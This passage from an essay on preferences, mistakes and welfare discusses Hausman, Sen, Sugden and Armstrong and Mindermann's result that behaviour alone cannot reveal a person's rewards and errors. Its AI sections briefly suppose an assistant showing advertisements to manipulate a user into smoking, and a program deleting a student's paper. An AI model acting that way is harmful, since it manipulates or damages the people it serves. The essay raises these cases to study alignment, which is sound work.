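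As Romeo's case illustrates, preferences on this account cause choices only together with beliefs. In an example Hausman takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Thoma has replied on behalf of revealed preference that Tony chose from a shorter menu, containing only the restaurants he thought were open. Hausman answers that the two men would then have made different choices, and that nobody could tell this by watching them.

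Hausman does not think economists can avoid mental states by defining preferences through hypothetical choices, either. Suppose someone has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast. An economist who says this person would choose toast is attributing to her a current disposition to choose toast if she believed she could have either. Hausman counts that disposition as a mental preference. He accepts Guala's point that committees and robots can have similar dispositions without having minds, and limits his own account to people.

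Tony's preference for Vesuvio is plainly unfulfilled. Ines's case is harder because the ranking is total. If a craving influences what she does on her break, a total ranking already includes it, so smoking comes first. Her wish to quit was only one consideration among several, and it was outweighed. The rationality assumption, which is one of the axioms of the economists' model as Hausman describes it, has become part of the meaning of "preference".

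Hausman contrasts total evaluations with overall evaluations, which are closer to what people ordinarily mean by preferences. An overall evaluation can compete with other influences on choice, such as a moral commitment or, presumably, a craving. Ines could judge that quitting is better overall and smoke anyway. Hausman thinks the total notion works well for many of economists' predictions but very poorly for understanding how people deliberate. He also regards the axioms as idealizations, since people sometimes settle for a good enough option when a better one is available. His view allows that Ines can fail, but her sister should look for the failure in a conflict between Ines's smoking and her overall evaluation.

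### Preferences as unobserved causes

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give a more general argument that preferences are real. They say a theory is committed to whatever must exist for it to be true on any acceptable interpretation. Nearly every economic theory of choice is committed to a preference ranking or something that does the same job. Researchers in other sciences provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories are committed to. Few people doubt that electrons exist, for example, though we can see only their traces, such as tracks in a cloud chamber. If economics is a normal science, economists should likewise believe in preferences, unless they have reason to doubt their theories.

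Gul and Pesendorfer, who confine economics to choices, could reply that choices are the only evidence economists use. Dietrich and List see no good reason to restrict the evidence to choices, but they also point out that even under that restriction, a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived.

The argument is only as good as the theories it relies on, and those theories also determine whether it supports the existence of unfulfilled preferences. Anyone who takes standard consumer theory literally has to accept that preferences are real, but also that people never fail to act on them. Dietrich and List don't insist on this kind of theory. They think it is an empirical question whether people maximize anything. If the best theory of smoking turned out to be one in which people give in to temptation, the same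 argument would be a reason to believe both that preferences are real and that people sometimes fail to act on them.

Dietrich and List want economists to use more kinds of evidence to choose between such theories. Several explanations fit the polite guest who takes a smaller apple than she would at home. She may be following a rule of manners, or hoping for her host's approval. These explanations predict different answers if someone asks her why she did it, and perhaps different behaviour at other tables.

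### What people say and how they feel

The economist John Harsanyi noted in 1955 that we have two indications of how much people value a situation: their choices, and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. If Ines says she wants to quit smoking, her sister has evidence about Ines's preferences other than the fact that Ines smokes.

The strength of this evidence depends on how an observer interprets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between treating what people say as a report on their own minds and treating it as more behaviour. An observer who treats it as behaviour, and assumes that every choice is the best available, will conclude that Ines said she wanted to quit because saying so was her best option, which may have been because she wanted to please her sister. To learn anything about smoking from her words, the observer has to assume that she is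 usually sincere and knows her own mind fairly well. These assumptions are easier to check than the rationality assumption. For example, her sister could find out whether Ines says the same thing to a stranger who doesn't care whether she smokes.

Feelings after a choice are also evidence, though they can mislead in both directions. Someone who makes a sensible bet and loses may wish she hadn't made it, so a person can feel regret without having regret in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Someone who returns a coat the next day may have chosen badly, but she may also have learned that it doesn't fit or changed her mind. The return is better evidence of a mistake if she has learned nothing new about the coat and says she was careless.

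A lack of regret can be just as misleading. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites experiments in which researchers changed people's preferences by getting them to choose an item, or merely by drawing their attention to it. If choosing the coat makes her like it more, her contentment a week later is weak evidence that she preferred it when she bought it.

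### Choosing against expected happiness

Some economists use happiness surveys in place of evidence from choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people would choose the option they expected to make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but allowed about 6 hours. Many respondents said both which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. The Denver surveys also used other wordings, such as satisfaction with life, in place of a happier life.

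| Who answered both questions | Same job both times | Happier with more sleep, would choose more money | Happier with more money, would choose more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

(The students could also say that the jobs would make them equally happy. The table leaves out the 8% who did, and rounding explains why their row doesn't add up to 100%.)

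Across all the scenarios, people's answers about what they would choose and what would make them happier agreed 83% of the time. When the answers disagreed, they usually did so in a consistent direction. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when asked about choice than when asked about happiness. Students rarely gave conflicting answers about an apple and an orange, but 35% said they would choose a more practical career over following an interest, despite expecting the interest to make them happier.

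Some of the disagreement came from asking the same people both questions. The percentage favouring an option differed between the questions by 10.8 points on average, but by 7.4 points when different people answered each question.

The researchers also had students rate the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. It alone accounted for 38% of the variation within each scenario, while the other eleven aspects together accounted for 21% and all twelve for 41%. But a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to predict choices among students who expected the same happiness.

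A student who picks the practical career may therefore be sacrificing some happiness for something else she wants. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises this possibility about the study, along with the question of whether such choices are mistakes. If they aren't, an observer who counted every choice against expected happiness as a mistake would report many unfulfilled preferences where there were none. The study can't show how often people make real mistakes of this kind, because nobody took a job and both answers were predictions.

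### Looking in the brain

A brain measurement might seem to avoid these difficulties, since Ines can't change her neurons' activity to please her sister. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain assigns each option a value on a single scale and then compares the values. They have found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, whose activity rises and falls with an option's value. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* makes the stronger claim that these values help cause choices.

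Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate such values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. Researchers estimate how much a monkey values a drink from its choices, so anything else that affects those choices, such as attention, will also appear to track value. The brain signals thought to represent value also depend on the alternatives. Tremblay and Schultz found in 1999 that neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the other option was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one.

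They also describe what they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Suppose the activity of some neurons perfectly matches the preferences inferred from a person's choices. To show that these neurons register what she values and not just what she is inclined to choose, researchers would need a case in which the two differ. But they have no way to measure value independently of her choices. The same difficulty arises with Ines. Before researchers could use a brain signal to show that she values quitting even though she smokes, they would need some other reason to think that the signal measures what she values.

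One could reply that researchers might learn to trust a signal by checking it in easy cases first, as with a thermometer. Hayden and Niv suggest tests of this kind. Neurons that register value should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when researchers change a preference without changing what the reward is worth. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the first test. On the second, they cite research in which activity in the orbitofrontal cortex did change with the preference.

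In their alternative, the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning rule that strengthens whatever turns out better than expected may eventually make the animal always take the third action, with the four actions having strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal has learned an excellent policy, but the strengths don't record that the second action was better than the first, or that the fourth was as good as the third.

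If Ines learned to smoke in this way, the reading on which her planner ignores rewards seems more plausible. Rewards shaped her habit, but she may no longer compare values when she lights a cigarette. Such learning can also produce mistakes. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. Assuming that people prefer rewards to punishments, they had a preference that they could have fulfilled but didn't.

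None of this refutes Dietrich and List, who distinguish the mind from the brain. When a cat comes into the kitchen as its owner prepares food, the best explanation is that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food there. If the smell of food then comes from the living room, we can predict that the cat will go there. We don't need to find a neuron for wanting food to make this prediction, and a description of every neuron involved would be far too complicated to use. A preference may be real in the same way without having its own place in the brain. A more serious worry for their view, raised by Bernheim and also discussed by Hayden and Niv, is that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose. In such cases, there was no earlier preference for the choice to frustrate.

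### Largely rational

Even with all this evidence, an observer has to decide which beliefs and desires to attribute to someone. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we can do this only by assuming that the person is largely rational. If Ines picks up an umbrella, we suppose that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, because together these make her action sensible. Without that assumption, we could equally say that she wants to get wet and believes umbrellas attract rain.

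On this view, rationality is part of what makes something a belief or a desire. Lewis described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Davidson compared preferences to lengths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we wouldn't know what a measurement of length meant if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. He concluded that we should likewise try to interpret people's preferences so that they don't form a cycle.

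The observer has to presume that people are largely rational before finding out what anyone wants, but this leaves open that the choice a person is making now is a mistake. Niplav's problem would return if the observer had to presume that every choice was the best available, since then no choice could be a mistake. A carpenter whose measurements of three planks form a cycle will conclude that she misread her tape, because her other measurements agree with one another. If they conflicted all the time, she would have no reason to think she was measuring length at all.

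Presuming that Ines is largely rational rules out the reading on which she always does what she likes least, but this presumption alone doesn't rule out the reading on which all her preferences are satisfied. That reading makes the best possible sense of her smoking, and is hard to reconcile only with the rest of what she does. Suppose she tells strangers that she wants to quit, throws away her cigarettes every Sunday and pays for a course. If she prefers to go on smoking, all of this is pointless or dishonest. On her sister's reading, she makes a mistake on each of her three daily breaks, but the rest of her behaviour makes sense.

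How much failure an observer can attribute to Ines therefore depends partly on how much else the observer knows about her. Three mistakes in four decisions about smoking would be many if those were the only decisions on record, but they are few compared with everything else she does in a day, most of which she does competently. Mistakes are also easier to attribute when there is an explanation for them. Nicotine is addictive, so it is easier to believe that Ines goes wrong about cigarettes than that she goes wrong just as often about which bus to take.

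The presumption doesn't supply a number, however. Her sister and a colleague could both think Ines largely rational and still disagree about what she prefers, because the colleague believes Ines enjoys smoking and talks about quitting out of guilt. More evidence about Ines might settle their disagreement. An observer who had only a record of when she smokes would have no evidence to weigh against her three cigarettes a day, and the presumption that she is largely rational would then favour the conclusion that she prefers to smoke.

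## The view that preference satisfaction is the wrong measure

Ines's sister and the colleague disagree about whether Ines prefers to smoke, but they could easily agree that smoking is bad for her. If what matters is how well her life goes, or what she is free to do, perhaps nobody has to settle what she prefers. Several economists and philosophers have responded to the trouble with preferences by proposing measuring something else.

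### Rational choices that harm the chooser

Sen noticed something close to niplav's problem decades earlier, in *Rational Fools* (1977). He pointed out that if a person's utility is only a record of her choices, she will appear to maximize it as long as she is consistent, even if she is "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

Unlike niplav, Sen complained that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, only one of which is the chooser's own welfare. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his argument depends on distinguishing self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment.

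Suppose a guard is about to beat Ana's friend, and Ana offers to take the beating instead. She may do it because watching would hurt her more than the blows. Sen calls this sympathy, and in this case she has chosen what is better for her. Or she may expect the beating to hurt her more than watching would, but think it wrong to let her friend be hurt. Sen calls this commitment, because she chooses something she believes is worse for her than an available alternative.

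If Ana acts from commitment, an observer can say that her choice left her worse off without supposing that she made a mistake. Correcting her reasoning wouldn't change that verdict. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that a person may prefer to take on a harm in someone else's place without being irrational, so a perfectly rational Ana might prefer to do so too. The example therefore counts against measuring welfare by corrected preferences as well as by revealed ones.

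But Ana's preference was fulfilled, since she wanted to spare her friend and did. Sen's argument is compatible with niplav's claim about preferences, but it implies that satisfying a person's preferences is the wrong measure of how well off she is. As with the person who always shares, an observer can't infer Ana's motive from her choice, and so can't tell whether the choice was bad for her. Even when a person acts purely from self-interest, the observer still has to ask whether she chose what was best for her, and answering that again requires a model of error.

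### Being attracted and being willing

A preference theorist can reply that only some preferences bear on welfare. Fanciullo develops this reply from one of Hausman's examples. Jill drinks water with dinner instead of wine because she promised her husband she would stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that the promise made her prefer water.

Fanciullo borrows two terms from the philosopher Chris Heathwood to explain why both descriptions sound right. A behavioural preference is the same as Hausman's total evaluation, so choices always reveal it. A genuine preference reflects only what attracts or repels a person, which leaves out Jill's promise. Fanciullo thinks that only genuine preferences are closely connected to welfare. He argues that revealed preference looked like a good measure of welfare because economists confused the two kinds of preference.

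Jill is an awkward case for niplav because she had a genuine preference for wine and could have fulfilled it, but made no mistake in not doing so. If "preference" means genuine preference, an observer looking for unfulfilled preferences has to accept that people sometimes act against their preferences, but doesn't have to accept that they are irrational when they do. The observer needs an account of Jill's motives to know why she drank water.

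Such an account is hard to find. Fanciullo doubts that asking people would be reliable enough, because they are often wrong about their own feelings, and he thinks their choices are even worse evidence. The distinction also doesn't clearly favour Ines's sister, because someone with a craving is attracted to cigarettes. Fanciullo accepts that a person who takes an addictive drug may be better off at that moment, because she enjoys it, even if the drug is bad for her later.

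He can at least explain Ana's case. Suppose she is genuinely attracted to the idea of saving her friend. She gains something when she sees that her friend is safe, but she is also averse to pain, and the pain may easily outweigh the gain. If it does, she is worse off overall, and this explanation refers only to her desires and aversions.

Fanciullo counts a preference as good for someone only if it appears to her to be satisfied. Otherwise, he argues, a person's life would improve whenever things went well for someone she wished well, even if she never heard about it. On his account, Rosa gains from the soup as long as she believes there is no fish in it. Critics of such views raise the case of a man who is deceived into thinking that his family loves him and his business is doing well. Fanciullo answers that the man's false beliefs still make him at least somewhat better off. A preference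 utilitarian who counts whether people really get what they want can't accept this as a full account of how well off the man or Rosa is.

Utilitarians could also reply by dropping the claim that satisfying a preference makes a person's life better. Ana's wish to take the beating would then count simply because it is hers. Sen's example is no longer an objection to this position, but utilitarians who adopt it need some other reason to satisfy preferences.

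### Preferences as evidence

Hausman thinks the best reason to satisfy people's preferences is that preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), he concludes that when they aren't, there is little reason to satisfy them. In a chapter of his book, *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), he argues that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. In the next chapter, *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he argues that economists can still use preferences, because preferences can be evidence of well-being whatever well-being turns out to be.

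Fanciullo lists three conditions under which Hausman would trust a choice as evidence: the person must know her options, judge them well, and choose in her own interest. Romeo fails the first condition, the gambler who thinks tails is due fails the second, and Ana fails the third if she acts from commitment. Economists can judge whether the conditions hold by relying on platitudes about what makes lives go well. Two examples are that good friends usually make a life go better and that adequate food does, other things being equal.

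This view has practical consequences for cost-benefit analysis, in which economists compare policies by what people would pay for their effects. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. In such cases, the amount they would pay is a poor guide to how much they would benefit.

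The evidential view is a real improvement in Ines's case. Her sister can say that smoking is bad for Ines because illness makes most people's lives worse, without first proving that Ines would rather quit. But to decide whether Ines's choices are evidence that smoking is good for her in some other way, the sister has to know whether Ines judges well on her breaks. The possibility of error matters even more in Karl's case, because we have no platitude about whether tea or coffee is better for him. His orders are nearly all the evidence we have, and they are good evidence only if he doesn't habitually order the wrong drink.

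Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, similarly argues that if economists treat preferences as evidence of welfare, someone still has to show that the evidence is reliable. The obvious way would be to compare people's preferences with a separate measure of their welfare, but economists who had such a measure would have much less use for the preferences.

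Fumagalli rejects the evidential view and holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Someone who agrees with him can say that friends are good for people because nearly everyone wants them. A hermit who knows what friendship is like and still doesn't want it may be no worse off alone, in which case Hausman's platitudes are generalizations about preferences. Fanciullo's reading of Hausman also ties welfare to preference, since it takes choosing in one's own interest to mean choosing by what genuinely attracts one. Hausman's defenders can point to people who have stopped wanting what they were long denied. It is hard to believe that food does them less good because they have learned to expect less of it.

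### What people are free to choose

Sugden's proposal is more radical, and an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Infante and colleagues describe helps to explain its appeal. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Anyone who wants to give the workers what they prefer must decide whether to go by their afternoon choices or their after-lunch ones, and the experiment gives no basis for deciding.

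In *The opportunity criterion*, Sugden (2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without assuming that anyone's preferences are coherent. A worker who can have an apple or a chocolate bar has more opportunity than one who can have only an apple, whichever she takes and whenever she takes it.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden writes that the failures of standard choice theory had long seemed to him systemic, and more than a collection of errors. His motive was partly to find out whether economists who gave up the assumption of coherent preferences would also have to give up the presumption in favour of markets. His hunch was that they wouldn't. Suppose Karl would swap a pear for an apple today and Rosa would swap an apple for a pear. A trader looking for profit has a reason to arrange the exchange, even if both would have refused it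 yesterday. Competition among such traders tends to make available whatever exchanges people are willing to make.

Of all these proposals, this one comes closest to removing niplav's difficulty, because an observer can compare two menus without asking whether anyone chose well from them. But the comparison is straightforward only when one menu contains everything on the other. If A ⊂ B, then B offers more opportunity than A. The rule doesn't rank a menu with only an apple against a menu with only a chocolate bar. Counting options doesn't help much, because three nearly identical chocolate bars would then rank above an apple and a chocolate bar, though most people would say the latter menu offers more real choice. It is hard to explain why without mentioning what people want or might come to want, and then the observer again has to decide which of those wants are real.

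What people start with also matters. Sen, discussing an older theory of markets, noted that a poor person may stay poor even after every mutually beneficial trade has taken place. Karl could be free to make any trade and still be unable to afford the fruit he wants.

Another difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer options. If Ines took a job in a building where smoking is banned, Sugden could count that job as one of her opportunities. If the government banned smoking at every workplace, she would have one option fewer, which counts as a loss under the rule about menus even if she were glad of it. Sugden has a better answer for the students who would have paid to switch off everyone's TikTok. He wants people collectively to have as much opportunity as possible to make whatever voluntary transactions they might want, and these students had no way to make a deal with everyone else.

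Fanciullo objects that opportunities are valuable only as a means. He imagines someone who has every possible opportunity throughout her life but sleeps through all of it. Her life surely doesn't go as well as that of someone who had the same opportunities and got much of what she wanted. This seems right, but Sugden need not deny it. He starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, so he can say that what the sleeper does with her opportunities is her own affair. The objection will persuade people who think policy should make lives go better, but it has less force against those who think policy should leave that to individuals.

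*Taking psychology seriously* criticises Sugden from another direction, using self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people need to feel they act of their own accord. The paper calls his criterion a step in the right direction but says it draws too little on psychology. But if an opportunity counted only when a person could freely take it up or refuse it, someone would have to judge whether Ines is acting freely when she lights a cigarette, which would restart the argument between her sister and the colleague.

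### Standards for a role

Designers of AI systems face a version of the same choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that an AI system should do the same on their behalf. The paper argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that those values may not fit on one scale. Someone deciding whether to care for a parent or take a job abroad may have no numerical value for either option. Preferences also change with time and context, so a machine that tries to satisfy them has no fixed target.

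Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. The standards for a narrow system would be specific to its task, while those for a general-purpose assistant would describe what a good assistant does. This would affect how developers use human judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse people's judgements about particular norms with their overall preferences. A person comparing two chatbot answers may prefer the flattering one but still recognise that the other is more honest.

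Suppose Ines asks an assistant where she can buy cigarettes. If its purpose is to satisfy her preferences, it has to estimate whether she really wants to smoke. It could instead follow a standard, such as answering any lawful question from an adult, never encouraging smoking, and helping her quit if she asks. Pharmacists follow rules like these without working out what each customer prefers.

The difficulty returns when the standard must cover harder cases. On Sunday, Ines tells the assistant not to help her buy cigarettes, whatever she says later. On Monday, during her break, she asks it where the nearest shop is. People could agree to give priority to either the earlier or the later request without claiming to know which one expresses her true preference. That is an advantage, because they can inspect the rule and change it. But to choose the rule that is better for people like Ines, they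 need to know which request is the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, so they need some account of benefit. The people who negotiate the standards can also be misinformed or short-sighted.

A preference theorist might welcome the standards but deny that they replace preferences. They could argue that a good standard for assistants gets people more of what they want than an assistant would by guessing at each user's wishes, and that we should choose between rival standards on that basis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that people could agree on despite their different values, and reject the idea that the best standard is whichever satisfies the most preferences in total. The two sides would probably accept many of the same rules, but they would disagree about whether to keep a standard everyone had agreed to if another would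 have given people more of what they wanted.

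## Can a person's errors be learned from behaviour?

Judging which of two standards gives people more of what they want requires knowing what they want, and their choices are a poor guide if they often make mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program could allow for a walker's temptation because its designers had built temptation into it. A better program would infer people's mistakes from long observation, so that nobody had to decide in advance which of Ines's choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no program can do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

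### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy in question. Even a complete record of what Ines does therefore can't rule out any view of what she wants. If she always stays indoors, for example, she might still want more than anything to stand in the rain, but have a planner that ignores that desire.

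Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards, but those kinds of doubt are less serious than doubt about errors. Doubling all of Karl's rewards wouldn't change his preferences, and if he is rational, an observer could learn how he ranks (4, 3) and (3, 4) by watching him shop at other prices. Observing more situations doesn't remove doubt about errors, because a planner can make errors in those situations too.

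Asking Ines doesn't remove the doubt either, because her policy includes what she says when her sister asks whether she wants to quit.

An observer could try to settle for probabilities. To calculate how likely Ines's policy π is if her reward function is R, the observer has to average over every planner p that she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The last term is how likely each planner was before the observer saw Ines do anything. The observer can't learn this from her behaviour, and can't use the formula without it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

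### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a machine has to act on Ines's behalf without knowing what she wants. Let M be the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy the machine could follow has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

Suppose some policy has regret M under a reward function R, where M is the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can get under R. If the value of the machine's policy is closer to the worst, its regret under R is at least M/2. If it is closer to the best, reversing the sign of every reward turns the best policy into the worst, and the machine's regret under the reversed rewards is at least M/2. Ines's behaviour fits both reward functions, so the machine can't rule out the one under which it does badly.

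For example, the machine may have to decide whether to order cigarettes for Ines. The right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, so a wrong decision has a regret of 2. If the machine tosses a coin, its decision is worth 0 to her on average, so its average regret is 1 whatever she wants. No other method can guarantee a smaller average regret.

The theorem is about the worst case. A sensible guess about Ines may well be right, but her behaviour can't guarantee that it is.

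### Simple explanations

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't eliminate the readings on which all of Ines's preferences are satisfied, all are frustrated, or she has none, even though the planner that keeps her out of the rain she longs for seems contrived.

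They measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and its reward function. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof has three steps:

1. Any reading that fits Ines yields her policy when we apply its planner to its reward function. The instruction to do so is short, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy.
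2. We can build each of the three degenerate readings from her policy with another short instruction. For the satisfied reading, it is "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest".
3. So the degenerate readings are about as short as any reading that fits her can be.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Ines does is a million bits long and each extra instruction takes at most 100 bits. Then every reading that fits her behaviour takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate readings take at most 1,000,100 bits.

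A second result is that we can take any reading that fits, including the sensible one, reverse the sign of every reward, and tell the planner to reverse them back before it starts. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. Ines's sister thinks Ines wants to refrain from smoking everywhere and makes a mistake when she smokes on her breaks. On the reversed reading, Ines wants to smoke everywhere and makes a mistake in the evenings, when she doesn't smoke. The two readings are about equally simple, and a machine that acted on the wrong one would do the opposite of what she wants.

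Both proofs depend on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sister's reading and every other reading takes pages, though anyone who chose such a language would in effect be assuming that she is right. The complexities of an object in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the extra instructions are short. Their results follow almost at once from this assumption. They argue, but can't prove, that ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense. Picking the highest reward, for instance, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

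Two readings that are "about equally simple" can still differ in length, and a defender of Occam's razor could use that difference to choose between them. When simplicity is converted into probability in the usual way, each extra bit halves a reading's probability, so a reading ten bits shorter than its reversal is about a thousand times more likely. But those ten bits may come only from whether the language records benefits or costs, which has nothing to do with Ines.

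Penalising slow programs might also help. On the satisfied reading, the planner has to recompute what Ines would do for every action it considers, which wastes computation. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the reading on which she has no preferences runs as fast as her policy. They also suggest that the other two could be sped up by letting the planner inspect the code that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings, but they expect that combining two degenerate readings, with one used in some situations and the other in the rest, could get around this.

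### Is the sensible reading complicated?

So far, the sister's reading could still be among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because any reading that matches human judgements about rationality has to contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. Their arguments are mostly informal, since a formal definition of a sensible reading would probably already solve the problem.

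One argument is that human errors are intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe a person fully, we would have to specify how large this effect is for each good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading of her behaviour is therefore long. But her policy already contains her responses to irrelevant numbers, so the argument doesn't by itself show that the reading needs any information beyond her policy.

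Armstrong and Mindermann's other main argument is that people disagree about what counts as an error, so any reading of a person's behaviour must also contain somebody's answers to the disputed questions. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People differ over which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. The argument is plausible, but disagreement doesn't show how much information is missing, because a few general principles might settle most of the disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann reply, in effect, that people have looked for such principles for thousands of years without agreeing on any, though they accept that this is not a proof.

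Even if the conjecture is false and the sister's reading is as short as any other, simplicity gives little reason to prefer that reading to its reversal.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observing behaviour. Examples are that people usually mean what they say, or that they tend to avoid pain. Economists who assume that everyone is rational are also making a very strong normative assumption.

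People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share some normative assumptions. This seems right. Ines's sister and the colleague disagree about cigarettes, but neither would think that Ines burns her hand on the stove because she likes it. But their agreement doesn't prove the assumption true, and an observer most needs help in the cases where people disagree.

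Looking inside a person might reveal some of what their behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She matches his bet, and the hand ends. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his behaviour that he has the two cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she calculates her chances from the cards and bets when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and bets when they are bad. But we would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that, and a human brain has no named variables.

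A machine that can influence people also needs normative assumptions to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Suppose an assistant shows Ines advertisements until she smokes all day. She might be rational and now want to smoke all day, or her preferences might be unchanged and the advertisements might have made her worse at satisfying them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine that assigns the first explanation a low probability can have a reason to change her behaviour, if the new preferences would be easy enough to satisfy.

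### Learning biases in simulated mazes

Researchers have tried to learn biases anyway, using a few assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) begins with a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes her lateness to random error can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish even later. If the program instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

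They tested their methods on simulated agents, whose real rewards they knew. Each agent moved around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and its moves sometimes failed to take it where it intended. One agent planned perfectly. Five had biases: two discounted the future in the way that leads to temptation, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, bringing the total to twelve agents.

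The researchers used a neural network as the planner. They inferred an agent's rewards by finding those with which the network best reproduced the agent's behaviour. They then calculated what percentage of the maximum real reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
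| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infer the rewards in 1,000 others | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from 8,000 tasks, starting with a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but only when the network was given known rewards or started out rational. Without either, the network was nearly useless for finding out what the agents wanted, even though it predicted their actions in new mazes better than any other method. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the network that started out rational. Its score for rewards was 2.6% for every agent, as one would expect if it had learned to predict actions without using the rewards at all, like the planner that makes Ines smoke whatever the rewards are.

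Shah and colleagues also found that the network itself reduced performance. When they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the perfect planner, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact calculation also recovered between 87.5% and 98.9% from the five biased agents, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. It did very badly with some of the noisy agents, recovering only 8.7% from the noisy version of the perfect planner. So in these mazes the biases often mattered less than noise. The researchers suspect that an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals most of what an observer needs, even if it plans its route badly.

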